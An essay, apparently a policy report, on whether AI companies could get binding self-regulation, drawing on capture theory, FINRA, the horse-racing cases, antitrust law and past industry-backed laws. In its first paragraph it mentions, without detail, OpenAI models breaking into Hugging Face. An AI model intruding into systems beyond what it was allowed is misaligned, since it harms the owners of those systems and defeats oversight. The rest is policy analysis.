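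Before the summer of 2026, most AI oversight was quiet in Culpepper's sense. Companies negotiated testing agreements with a small government office, and the arguments were about computing thresholds and the wording of safety frameworks. Culpepper expected this to change. In a June interview, Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), he said that the public wanted guardrails while the elite wanted to "let it rip", and that Dario Amodei wanted regulation "on his terms". He suggested that an attack that disabled hospitals, for example, could set off a larger reaction than any corporate scandal he had studied. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

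In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee described how a scandal can lead to a law. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin held hearings on Goldman Sachs and read out emails in which its staff disparaged an investment the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans had been filibustering the Dodd-Frank financial reform. They still disliked the bill, but they didn't want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their resistance collapsed within days. Lee added that in their survey experiments, reading real news stories about a corporate scandal consistently made people more supportive of regulating companies.

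Some of the same conditions existed in the autumn of 2026, when there had been an alarming event and several senators had bills ready. But no filibuster collapsed, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. One possible reason is that AI was getting more attention but not yet deciding many votes, since it was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign. Another is partisanship. Prospect, a British magazine, recounts Culpepper and Lee's view that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 changed little because Republicans and Democrats never agreed on what it meant. A president who calls warnings about AI a hoax makes a similar split more likely.

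Under Culpepper's argument, companies that want regulation face a tradeoff. While an issue gets little public attention, they can shape the text of a bill, but few legislators feel any urgency to pass it. Public attention makes a law more likely, but the companies lose control of what goes into it. They may regain some control after the law passes, because somebody still has to choose the tests and decide who counts as an independent evaluator, and few voters will follow those decisions. Dodd-Frank was also changed later, when it was getting less public attention. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from some of its requirements, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed five years later.

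### Stigler's theory, and what would count as proof

The economist George Stigler is unusual in starting from companies that want regulation. In 1971 he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help an industry in ways the industry can't manage alone, such as keeping out new competitors or keeping prices up, and in return politicians get votes and money. For example, the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and tighter where lorries competed most directly with the railways.

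The economist Sam Peltzman modified the theory in 1976. He argued that a politician who gives an industry everything it asks for will lose support among its customers, so the usual result is a compromise that favours the industry less than Stigler suggested.

Stigler's followers would explain the AI companies' proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, a few firms control most of the resources, and officials must get their expertise from the companies they regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses capture as an argument against having a central government regulator. It adds that professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and doctors, might also try to use the regulator for their own benefit. The warning is fair, but an industry-funded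 private body depends on the companies it oversees for both expertise and money.

Other scholars think that people make accusations of capture far too easily. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter wants critics to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's efforts caused the move. A policy that matches what the industry wanted is not enough. If Congress passed Anthropic's framework, Anthropic's support would not prove capture. A critic would need to find, for example, a threshold that kept out rivals without making anyone safer, and then trace it to Anthropic's lobbying.

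### What studies of AI companies have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as any outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which can include weak rules or no rules. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts who did not then work for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that these companies would be regulated too little, the opposite of Stigler's classic case. They did not think American AI policy had been captured yet.

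Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These are informed impressions that predate the 2026 proposals, and they don't show how much any channel changed a policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), calling the situation an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often alongside the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But they state that the study doesn't measure how far capture occurs, and a count from news articles depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover. An industry that lobbied hard and lost would also have used many of the listed tactics.

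*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments that federal agencies had received on AI. Business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, although they would be expected to cite more if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to regulatory capture.

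This doesn't rule out influence by the companies, because a firm whose chief executive can speak to the president has less need to write a well-referenced comment. Neither Zuckerberg's telephone call in August nor his conversation with the Speaker at a state dinner appears in a public docket. Tran and colleagues also studied only what commenters submitted, not what officials did with it. No published study isolates how much AI companies' lobbying changed a federal decision.

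### Companies that ask for rules on themselves

If the general studies are taken at face value, the three laboratories will keep failing while the White House opposes binding rules, and a president who wanted such rules would matter more than any company joining or leaving the coalition. In the sample of 98 issues, the administration pushed for change on twelve, and major change followed within two years on seven of them. The studies also suggest that federal oversight, if it comes, may well arrive as one large law after years without change.

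But a request for regulation differs from ordinary lobbying in ways that could help or hurt its chances. Opponents of a new rule usually argue that it will ruin the industry, which is harder to argue when the industry's leaders have asked for the rule. However, each standard the laboratories adopt voluntarily can make a law seem less urgent. Neither effect appears in the data, because so few of the issues involved companies seeking limits on themselves.

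The AI frontier also has unusually few companies. Smith studied positions shared by thousands of firms, none of which could speak for business on its own. At the AI frontier, one chief executive can divide a united industry by changing his mind, as Elon Musk nearly did within ten days in July.

Time may be the biggest difference between these issues and AI oversight. Most of the 98 issues had gone on for at least six years, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that change became more likely the longer they watched. An advocate of lower payroll taxes can lose for six years and try again. In AI, a law drafted for the models of 2026 might not pass until 2032, when very little of what it describes would still be in use.

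## How did brokers get a self-regulator with legal power, and could AI companies get one the same way?

In the 1930s, American securities dealers asked Congress for binding rules on their own industry and got them in the Maloney Act of 1938, which still gives FINRA its legal power. FINRA is the usual model for an AI self-regulator, but the dealers' success is a less encouraging precedent for AI companies than it looks, because the dealers were negotiating with a government that was ready to regulate them directly.

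### From an industry code to an act of Congress

The dealers worked "over the counter", trading shares and bonds directly with customers and each other instead of on an exchange. Wall Street did not welcome regulation at first. According to a timeline by the SEC Historical Society, major firms protested the Securities Act of 1933 by refusing to bring new stock issues to market.

That same year, the National Industrial Recovery Act let a trade group write a "code of fair competition" for its whole industry, which became law once the president approved it. The securities dealers formed a committee to write theirs. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* describes how the committee developed examinations to check that salesmen were qualified and trustworthy, and how its regional officials tried to stop dealers from offering discounts that undercut the market. A dealer could support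 the code because the examinations protected investors, or because the curbs on discounts protected dealers from price competition at their customers' expense.

In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry*, partly because Congress had let the president and trade groups make law for whole industries with almost no guidance. The dealers had already begun talks about moving their code under the SEC, but the ruling left them without an enforceable code. Joseph P. Kennedy, the SEC's first chairman, assured them that a skeleton organisation would preserve the good parts of the code and that the Commission would support a new effort to organise.

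The dealers wanted their enforcement powers back, because without them a firm that kept to the standards could lose business to one that didn't. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, administration officials asked the SEC to enforce the old codes itself, but the SEC favoured an independent self-regulator. In 1936 the SEC and the dealers' organisation began drafting a law together. Senator Francis Maloney sponsored the bill, which reached Congress in October 1937.

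The SEC could also threaten to supervise dealers itself. William O. Douglas, who became its chairman in 1937, wanted the industry to handle daily supervision while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled". The Senate committee's report on the Maloney bill described the alternative as many more SEC branch offices, much higher public spending and detailed regulation of dealers' conduct. So a dealer who disliked the bill had reason to expect something worse if it failed.

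Congress supplied the legal power through the Maloney Act, which let an association of dealers register with the SEC if it met certain conditions, such as fair disciplinary procedures and fair representation of its members. The act did not require dealers to join, but it let the association forbid its members to give non-members better terms than they gave the general public. A dealer who stayed out could therefore lose the trade discounts on which much of the business depended. The act also overrode any conflicting federal law, which gave the association some protection from antitrust suits.

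The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939. That month, Maloney (1939) told dealers in San Francisco that the new law was a "completely non-political" subject, which few people would say about AI oversight.

By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered broker-dealers, or 82%, had joined the NASD. In 1983 Congress required nearly all the rest to join, which relieved the SEC of supervising them directly. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, partly to spare firms that belonged to both from duplicate rules and inspections.

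Demis Hassabis also proposes to start with voluntary participation and make it compulsory later. Brokers took 44 years to make that change, although the discounts had persuaded most of them to join long before. An AI body would need a comparable commercial incentive, which the government could provide by buying only models that had passed the body's tests. The threat of government regulation is harder to reproduce. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could freeze a company's models overnight. But President Trump opposes a permanent regulator, so an AI company that rejects self-regulation can reasonably hope for no regulation at all.

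### How FINRA's power works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that lives mainly on its members' fees. Besides writing and enforcing rules, it licenses securities professionals, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its power over a firm works as follows:

1. **Registration.** A firm that wants to trade securities for the public must register with the SEC and join FINRA, which checks its finances, staff and plans for supervision.
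2. **Rules.** FINRA sends most proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve them if they are consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
3. **Examination.** FINRA's staff inspect the firm and can demand documents and testimony. A person who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.
4. **Discipline.** FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, which usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal within FINRA.
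5. **Outside review.** The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal court of appeals.
6. **Exclusion.** A firm that FINRA expels no longer has the membership that the law requires, so it must stop dealing with the public.

Exclusion gives force to the other steps, because a firm can't escape an inspection or a fine by resigning.

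### What an AI body would lack without a statute

Members of SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, could agree by contract to accept inspections and even fines, and a court might enforce that agreement. But a laboratory that resigned would still be free to release its models.

SAFA would also be more exposed to lawsuits. Courts generally protect securities self-regulators from damages claims over their regulatory decisions. If a private AI body lacked such protection, any developer whose model it failed could sue for lost revenue, which might be many times the body's budget.

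Putting the body under the SEC, as the Treasury secretary reportedly proposed, would not fill the gap. The securities laws define a self-regulatory organisation as a stock exchange, a registered association of brokers and dealers, a clearing agency (which settles trades) or, for some purposes, the board that writes rules for municipal bonds. An AI model is not a security, and training one does not make a company a broker. The SEC can require companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about serious risks, and can punish them for misleading statements. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology would go well beyond that, and in recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic importance.

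A supervising agency would also offer less protection from the White House than it once did. In 1935, on the same day as *Schechter*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that limited the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled against laws protecting the heads of such agencies. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality of...*, asked whether opponents could now challenge the agencies' existence. Even if they can't, a president who disliked an AI body's rule could press the supervising agency to reject it, and replace officials who refused.

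### How much power Congress can give a private body

An act of Congress would solve most of these problems, but it would still have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. This constitutional rule lets a private body help a federal agency only if the body is subordinate to the agency and the agency supervises its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule's basic form to two cases about coal.

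In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave companies power over their competitors. Congress then changed the law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

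If Congress gave SAFA's founders the power to write binding rules for Meta and xAI, the law would look much like the one in *Carter Coal*. If an agency had to approve the founders' rules before they took effect and could rewrite them, the law would look more like the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

The agency does not have to review the private body's work closely before approving it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the use of a private corporation to help run a federal telecommunications subsidy. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the corporation's figures. The Court replied that it was enough for the agency's consent to be necessary, "regardless of how freely given". The ruling helps the case for an AI body that writes standards, but it offers less support for one that investigates and punishes people, as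 FINRA does, because the corporation had an advisory role.

### The horse-racing cases

Horse racing provides the best test of a FINRA-style enforcer. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of policing doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains that Congress modelled the scheme on securities regulation. Five of the nine seats on the Authority's board go to people from outside the industry.

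In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the scheme because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules the way the SEC can change FINRA's. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month, in nearly the same words as the securities statute. The appeals courts have since accepted the rule-making part of the scheme, and the dispute is now about enforcement.

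In December 2025, in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers. It reasoned that the FTC can review every penalty from scratch and could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers attacked the law as a whole, they also had to show that it could never operate constitutionally.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026, in its third opinion in the litigation (FBT Gibbons, *Off to the Races*, 2026). The Authority can investigate, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval. Its penalties take effect at once unless an FTC judge or the Commission suspends them, and an accused person might settle before anyone in government has looked at the case. The court found that review at the end of this process came too late to put the FTC in charge.

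Both courts describe the same powers accurately and differ over how early the government has to step in.

The Justice Department defends the Authority by citing its limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority decides from a race video that a jockey broke the rule, an FTC judge can check the decision by watching the same video, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The example works less well for AI, because an agency checking a finding that a model can help build a biological weapon would need access to the model, secure computers and people who know how to run the test. Unless it had a technical office like CAISI to advise it, the agency could have the legal power to make the final decision without being able to judge the evidence.

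### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

FINRA has faced its own challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm it tried to expel through an expedited procedure. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* reports. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the firm to close its securities business, which a later win at the SEC could not undo.

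A blocked AI release might fall into the same category. A developer that loses two months to a mistaken finding can't recover that time, and its model may no longer be competitive in a fast-moving market. If courts followed the reasoning in *Alpine*, a private body could probably recommend a block, but a federal agency would have to review the recommendation before the block took effect. The agency would need to act quickly, or developers would release their models in the meantime.

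The ruling was narrow, and FINRA still operates much as before. But one of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have gone further. He thought FINRA was probably a private entity exercising significant executive power, which only the president and his officers may do, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* notes that Walker had earlier described FINRA's activities as controlled by the government "from start to finish".

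FINRA could face a legal problem under either description. If it is private, the government may supervise it too little. If it is part of the government, its leaders may be federal officers, whom the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint. More government control helps with the first problem but can worsen the second. Congress could avoid both by letting a private body run the tests while properly appointed officials decide what to do about the results. It could also give the whole job to a public agency, to which the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply.

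The main disputes stood as follows in late 2026:

| Dispute | Latest known ruling | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The horse-racing Authority's enforcement powers | The Sixth Circuit upheld them in December 2025, and the Fifth struck them down in June 2026 | Requests for Supreme Court review, pending on 8 September |
| *Alpine v. FINRA* | A trial judge dismissed most of the remaining claims in April 2026 | A claim to a jury trial, which the judge said belonged in an appeals court |
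| *Smith v. SEC and FINRA* | The Sixth Circuit ruled for FINRA on procedural grounds in March 2026 | The constitutional arguments about FINRA's structure |

The Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. The Justice Department had advised it to refuse, calling the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* noted that the department had not defended FINRA's structure. The department defended the horse-racing law much more directly in August 2026, when it asked the Court to take up the Fifth Circuit's decision. On 3 December, Berry (2026) argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers.

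If the Supreme Court accepts a case in the autumn, it usually decides it by the following summer, so a clear answer may not come before mid-2027. Legislators who don't want to wait could require an agency to approve each serious penalty, which would satisfy much of the Fifth Circuit's objection.

### When competitors agree to hold back

Antitrust law is a more immediate problem for the laboratories because it applies to SAFA even if Congress does nothing. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint standards are common and mostly legal. Three laboratories would run little risk if they developed shared tests and then decided separately what to do about the results. The risk would be much greater if they agreed to limit the capability of the models they train, or to deny computing power to any developer SAFA had not certified.

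Good intentions might not protect AI laboratories from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and the engineers could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

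Companies can also use a standards body to shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' conduct from antitrust law. Developers of open models could bring a similar complaint if SAFA's closed-model founders wrote a standard that only closed models could meet.

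White House encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 therefore does not protect a later agreement to limit capabilities. The accord itself restricts competition very little, since each company monitors its own models.

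Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk with an exemption, as it did for securities dealers. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, provided the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Before carrying out a plan, companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge it.

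SAFA's design matters too. It could have an independent board, publish objective criteria, test non-members' models on equal terms and keep each company's plans from the others. Having each laboratory set its own capability limit would also be safer than having them all promise to observe a common one. But a laboratory may be willing to stop only if its competitors stop too, and a promise with that condition is hard to present as an independent decision.

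### Why frontier models are harder to supervise than brokers

FINRA's examiners can check whether a brokerage has enough capital or charged a customer more than it disclosed. They may disagree about a case, but they know what they are measuring. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models isn't settled. Models reach the top of benchmark scales, test results carry uncertainty that testers don't report, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. The researchers recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring them continuously, instead of relying on a single test before release. This would handle changes to models better, but a company can follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model.

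An AI self-regulator would have so few members that expelling one could disrupt both the market and its own finances. FINRA can usually expel a firm without either problem because it has thousands of members. If the six companies that signed the September accord shared an AI body's costs equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. Charging larger companies more could make the body depend even more on one or two of them, and companies might challenge any formula in court. In April 2026 the companies that run the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes won a ruling against the horse-racing Authority's fees, which it had based on each state's total prize money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026).

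Peer discipline would also be awkward. A broker can sit on a panel judging a broker from another city and gain little from the result. If OpenAI faced a disciplinary hearing, the people who best understood its models would mostly work for Google or Anthropic, which would gain customers if it lost. This is close to the conflict of interest that troubled the Supreme Court in *Carter Coal*, so an AI body would probably need judges with no current ties to any AI company. A small membership does have an advantage, because inspectors could get to know every company well.

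Finally, some of the body's findings would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues expect the body to be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would have access to every laboratory's unreleased models. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory concerned, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels in place from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits.

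Secrecy would complicate the appeals that make FINRA's powers legally acceptable. A broker can see the evidence against it and dispute it before the SEC and a court. An AI developer's engineers might lack the security clearance to learn exactly why their model had failed. Board members from rival laboratories could not safely see the results either, so the body's staff and government officials would have to make the most serious decisions without them.

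## When has an industry obtained the regulation it asked for?

Like the securities dealers who won the Maloney Act, radio broadcasters, aviation companies, electric utilities and the largest American cigarette maker all asked for federal regulation and eventually got it. Each waited roughly five years or more, and in each case the request explains the content of the law better than its timing.

### Radio and the Act of 1927

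In February 1922 Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, brought broadcasters, manufacturers and officials to Washington for the first of four radio conferences. Two stations using the same frequency can make each other inaudible, so most broadcasters wanted somebody to assign frequencies and enforce the assignments. Hoover remarked that this was one of the few cases he knew where everyone concerned wanted more regulation.

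Hoover had little power to provide it. Congress had written the Radio Act of 1912 mainly for ships. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the act let him grant licences but not refuse them, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. He had to assign each applicant the frequency that would cause the least interference.

The objections were mostly about who should hold the new power. Many senators wanted an independent commission to have it rather than Hoover, a likely presidential candidate, while the House favoured his department. Towns had also been making their own rules for radio, and Kirkpatrick's *Regulation before Regulation* describes a struggle over how much of this local control should survive. Most histories of radio leave that struggle out.

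For several years Hoover relied on the stations to cooperate. Then Zenith, a manufacturer with a station in Chicago, objected to its limit of two hours of broadcasting a week and moved to a frequency the government had reserved for Canada. Hoover's department took Zenith to court, and in April 1926 a judge ruled that Hoover had no power to punish the company. Most of the industry had wanted to strengthen Hoover's arrangement, but it was brought down by a company whose president had been the first president of the National Association of Broadcasters.

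Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power as they liked. The new regulator later called the situation "almost hopelessly involved", in a report quoted by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, ten months after the Zenith ruling. The act created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could assign frequencies, limit a station's power and hours, and refuse licences that would not serve the public interest.

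The ruling explains the timing much better than the industry's support does, since Congress had known about that support for five years. Kirkpatrick writes that Congress "dithered" until court decisions and political wrangling forced it to act. The economist Thomas Hazlett gives the industry a larger role. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), he argued that judges could have solved the interference problem by treating frequencies as property, as an Illinois court began to do in late 1926. In his account, Hoover and the large broadcasters preferred licensing because it would keep out competitors.

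Later events give Hazlett some support. Stations affiliated with the national networks received 21 of the 24 "clear channels", frequencies on which a single station could reach a very large area. But the networks' stations usually had the best equipment, so a commission that cared only about reception might have made similar choices.

*The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* notes that Congress gave the new Commission no resources, that the Senate did not confirm all its members, and that the Commission lost two of them within a year. It still did its main job. The number of stations fell from 681 in 1927 to 606 in 1929, according to the Census Bureau's historical statistics, and a reallocation of frequencies in 1928 made the remaining stations easier to hear, though many educational stations lost out. In 1934 Congress replaced the Commission with the Federal Communications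 Commission, which still licenses broadcasters.

### Aviation and the Act of 1926

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could fly paying passengers without a federal pilot's licence, in an aircraft no federal official had inspected. Manufacturers and operators wanted this to change because crashes frightened away passengers, insurers and investors. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* says companies with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards.

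Few people defended the lack of rules. Some members of Congress doubted that the federal government could regulate a flight that stayed within one state. A bigger obstacle was a quarrel over military aviation. Army General Billy Mitchell was campaigning for a separate air force, and some plans would have put civil and military flying under one department. The Senate passed a civil aviation bill in 1922, but the House did not.

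In September 1925 a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm over Ohio and 14 people died. Mitchell publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence, and the army court-martialled him for it. Coolidge asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead a board on aviation policy. A House committee under Florian Lampert was already investigating, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* reports that the committee's findings were much less radical than Coolidge had expected. Most of them matched the Morrow board's. The president and the two inquiries largely agreed, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926.

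The act put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. It also required the department to promote commercial flying by establishing airways and running navigation aids. Airlines were therefore asking for a service as well as rules, since no airline could afford to light a route across the country by itself.

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the act. According to another FAA history, Coolidge signed it at the urging of industry leaders. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls the act a triumph of the president's own philosophy and his "often-overlooked political skill". The essay is probably generous to Coolidge, since the Coolidge Foundation published it, but Downs has a point about timing. The industry had been asking for regulation for years, and the president's full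 backing was new.

The *Shenandoah* disaster had only an indirect effect. The act would not have covered a military airship, but the disaster made Coolidge deal with the military quarrel that had been holding up the civil bill. The Post Office also helped. In 1925 Congress let it hire private companies to carry airmail, which created a group of businesses with government contracts and an urgent need for safe routes.

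It is hard to measure how much safer the act made flying, because systematic federal accident records began with the act. The arrangement lasted 12 years. In 1935 a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, and a Senate inquiry criticised the department's management of navigation aids. The department had been promoting the airlines, policing them and investigating crashes in which its own equipment might be at fault. Congress moved civil aviation to a new authority in 1938. An AI regulator that also had to keep American companies ahead of China would face a similar conflict.

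### Electricity and the Act of 2005

Electric utilities relied on voluntary rules for decades. After the 1965 north-east blackout, they set up the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid but couldn't punish anyone who ignored them. First and Faugust (2025) write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that compliance depended on peer pressure and self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now supervises NERC, so they know the system well but are not neutral.

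Peer pressure became less effective at keeping the grid reliable as electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, because a company that skimped on reliability could undercut its rivals while everyone on the same grid shared the risk. In December 1997 a panel set up by NERC recommended mandatory standards, and in February 1999 NERC's board approved the text of a proposed law. Utilities, rural cooperatives, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron supported it. NERC borrowed much of the design from securities self-regulation.

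The drafters' hardest arguments were about regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power. Once the drafters had settled on a text, members of Congress put it into several bills. But these bills would also have restructured the electricity industry, which was far more controversial, and none passed.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. The case for enforcement was unusually strong because the right rules already existed and companies had broken them. It would be harder to argue for enforcement after an AI accident, because frontier developers have no common technical standard for an investigator to check them against. A voluntary body such as SAFA could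 make a later law more likely just by writing a common standard.

Even so, Congress took almost two more years. A year after the blackout, Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout* reported that the bill had stalled in the Senate over an unrelated plan to protect the makers of a polluting fuel additive from lawsuits. FMLink's *NERC highlights progress one year after August 14 blackout* (2004) quoted NERC's president complaining that "we are still waiting". Few people opposed the reliability standards themselves, but they were part of a huge and contentious energy bill. AI testing could be delayed in the same way if leaders attach it to a fight over state laws.

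President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, after House negotiators gave up the lawsuit protection. The act contained, almost word for word, the text that NERC's board had approved six and a half years earlier.

#### How FERC supervises NERC

The act let FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC. The two now divide the work as follows:

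1. **Writing standards.** NERC develops them through a process that includes industry experts and public comment. They become binding in the United States only when FERC approves them. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself.
2. **Deciding who must comply.** NERC keeps a register of companies that own, operate or use the main power grid. A company can challenge its registration within NERC and then before FERC.
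3. **Enforcement.** NERC delegates most inspections to six regional bodies. Under guidelines that FERC has approved, a company can face a fine of up to about $1.3 million per day for each violation. It can appeal to FERC, which can also investigate violations itself.
4. **Control of the organisation.** FERC approves NERC's budget, bylaws and procedures.

FERC can't rewrite rules as the SEC can. The Fifth Circuit first objected to a similar limit in horse racing regulation. FERC can order a new standard, which partly answers that objection, but anyone copying the model for AI would be safer also giving the agency the power to rewrite rules.

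Before the act passed, NERC had already turned its old policies into 90 measurable standards, and in April 2005 it began asking companies to follow them voluntarily, according to NERC's list of milestones. FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC submitted under the act. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

#### Industry request or blackout?

The text of 1999 shows that the industry asked for mandatory rules before the 2003 blackout. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* describes officials and industry representatives arguing for such rules after the blackout, which makes the industry look as if it were reacting to events. First and Faugust more accurately describe the industry as having written the law and the blackout as having supplied the political momentum to pass it.

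*Electric Utility Restructuring*, a report for Congress by Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005), mentions California's troubled experiment with electricity competition and Enron's bankruptcy as reasons for concern besides the blackout. But both had happened by the end of 2001 without producing a law. Control of the White House or Congress did not change between the blackout and the act either, so the blackout is the best explanation for the timing.

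The United States has not had another uncontrolled blackout on the scale of 2003, which is encouraging but proves little because such events are so rare. The clearest failure came in February 2021, when freezing weather disabled power plants in Texas and more than 4.5 million people lost power. FERC and NERC had recommended better winter preparation after a similar freeze in 2011, but NERC had no mandatory standard for it in force. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* asked whether the benefits had justified the cost of compliance, which is difficult to calculate because the main benefit is preventing blackouts.

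### Tobacco and the Act of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, first fought federal regulation and then campaigned for it. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given the FDA that authority. Soon after, Philip Morris announced that it wanted Congress to give the agency that power, on suitable terms.

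Philip Morris's reasons for seeking regulation are unusually well documented because state lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to publish its internal papers. McDaniel and Malone analysed about 3,000 relevant documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. Executives told the board that regulation would help the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. In a poll the company commissioned, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% once they knew it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder rules from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

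Philip Morris's lawyers wrote model legislation, and the company gave members of Congress language to use. It also tried to hide how strongly it supported two bills so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating to Congress.

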